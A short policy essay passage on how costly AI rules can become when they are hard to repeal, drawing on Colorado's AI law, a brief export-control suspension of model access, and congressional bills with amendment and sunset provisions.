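A rule that costs little at first can become expensive if nobody can repeal it. Britain kept its four-mile-an-hour limit on road vehicles for 31 years. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which required companies to manage the risk of discrimination in decisions such as hiring. The governor signed a narrower replacement in May 2026, before the original had taken effect. This is only partly reassuring, because companies had strong reasons to fight the law and had not yet built their businesses around it. A company that has already paid to comply with a rule may want it kept so that its competitors have to keep paying too.

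Orders to a single company are easier to reverse than statutes. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, and access resumed the next day.

Legislators can also decide in advance how a rule will change. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, changing the definition of the models it covers would take a joint resolution of Congress, so an outdated threshold could stay in force for years. Winter and Bullock would let the regulator update such definitions itself. A rule can also expire on a set date, as the draft House bill's limits on state laws would. If a waiting period or a halt had an expiry date, its supporters would have to return to Congress with whatever they had learned from the delay. But if Congress was deadlocked on that date, the protection would lapse however dangerous the models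 had become.
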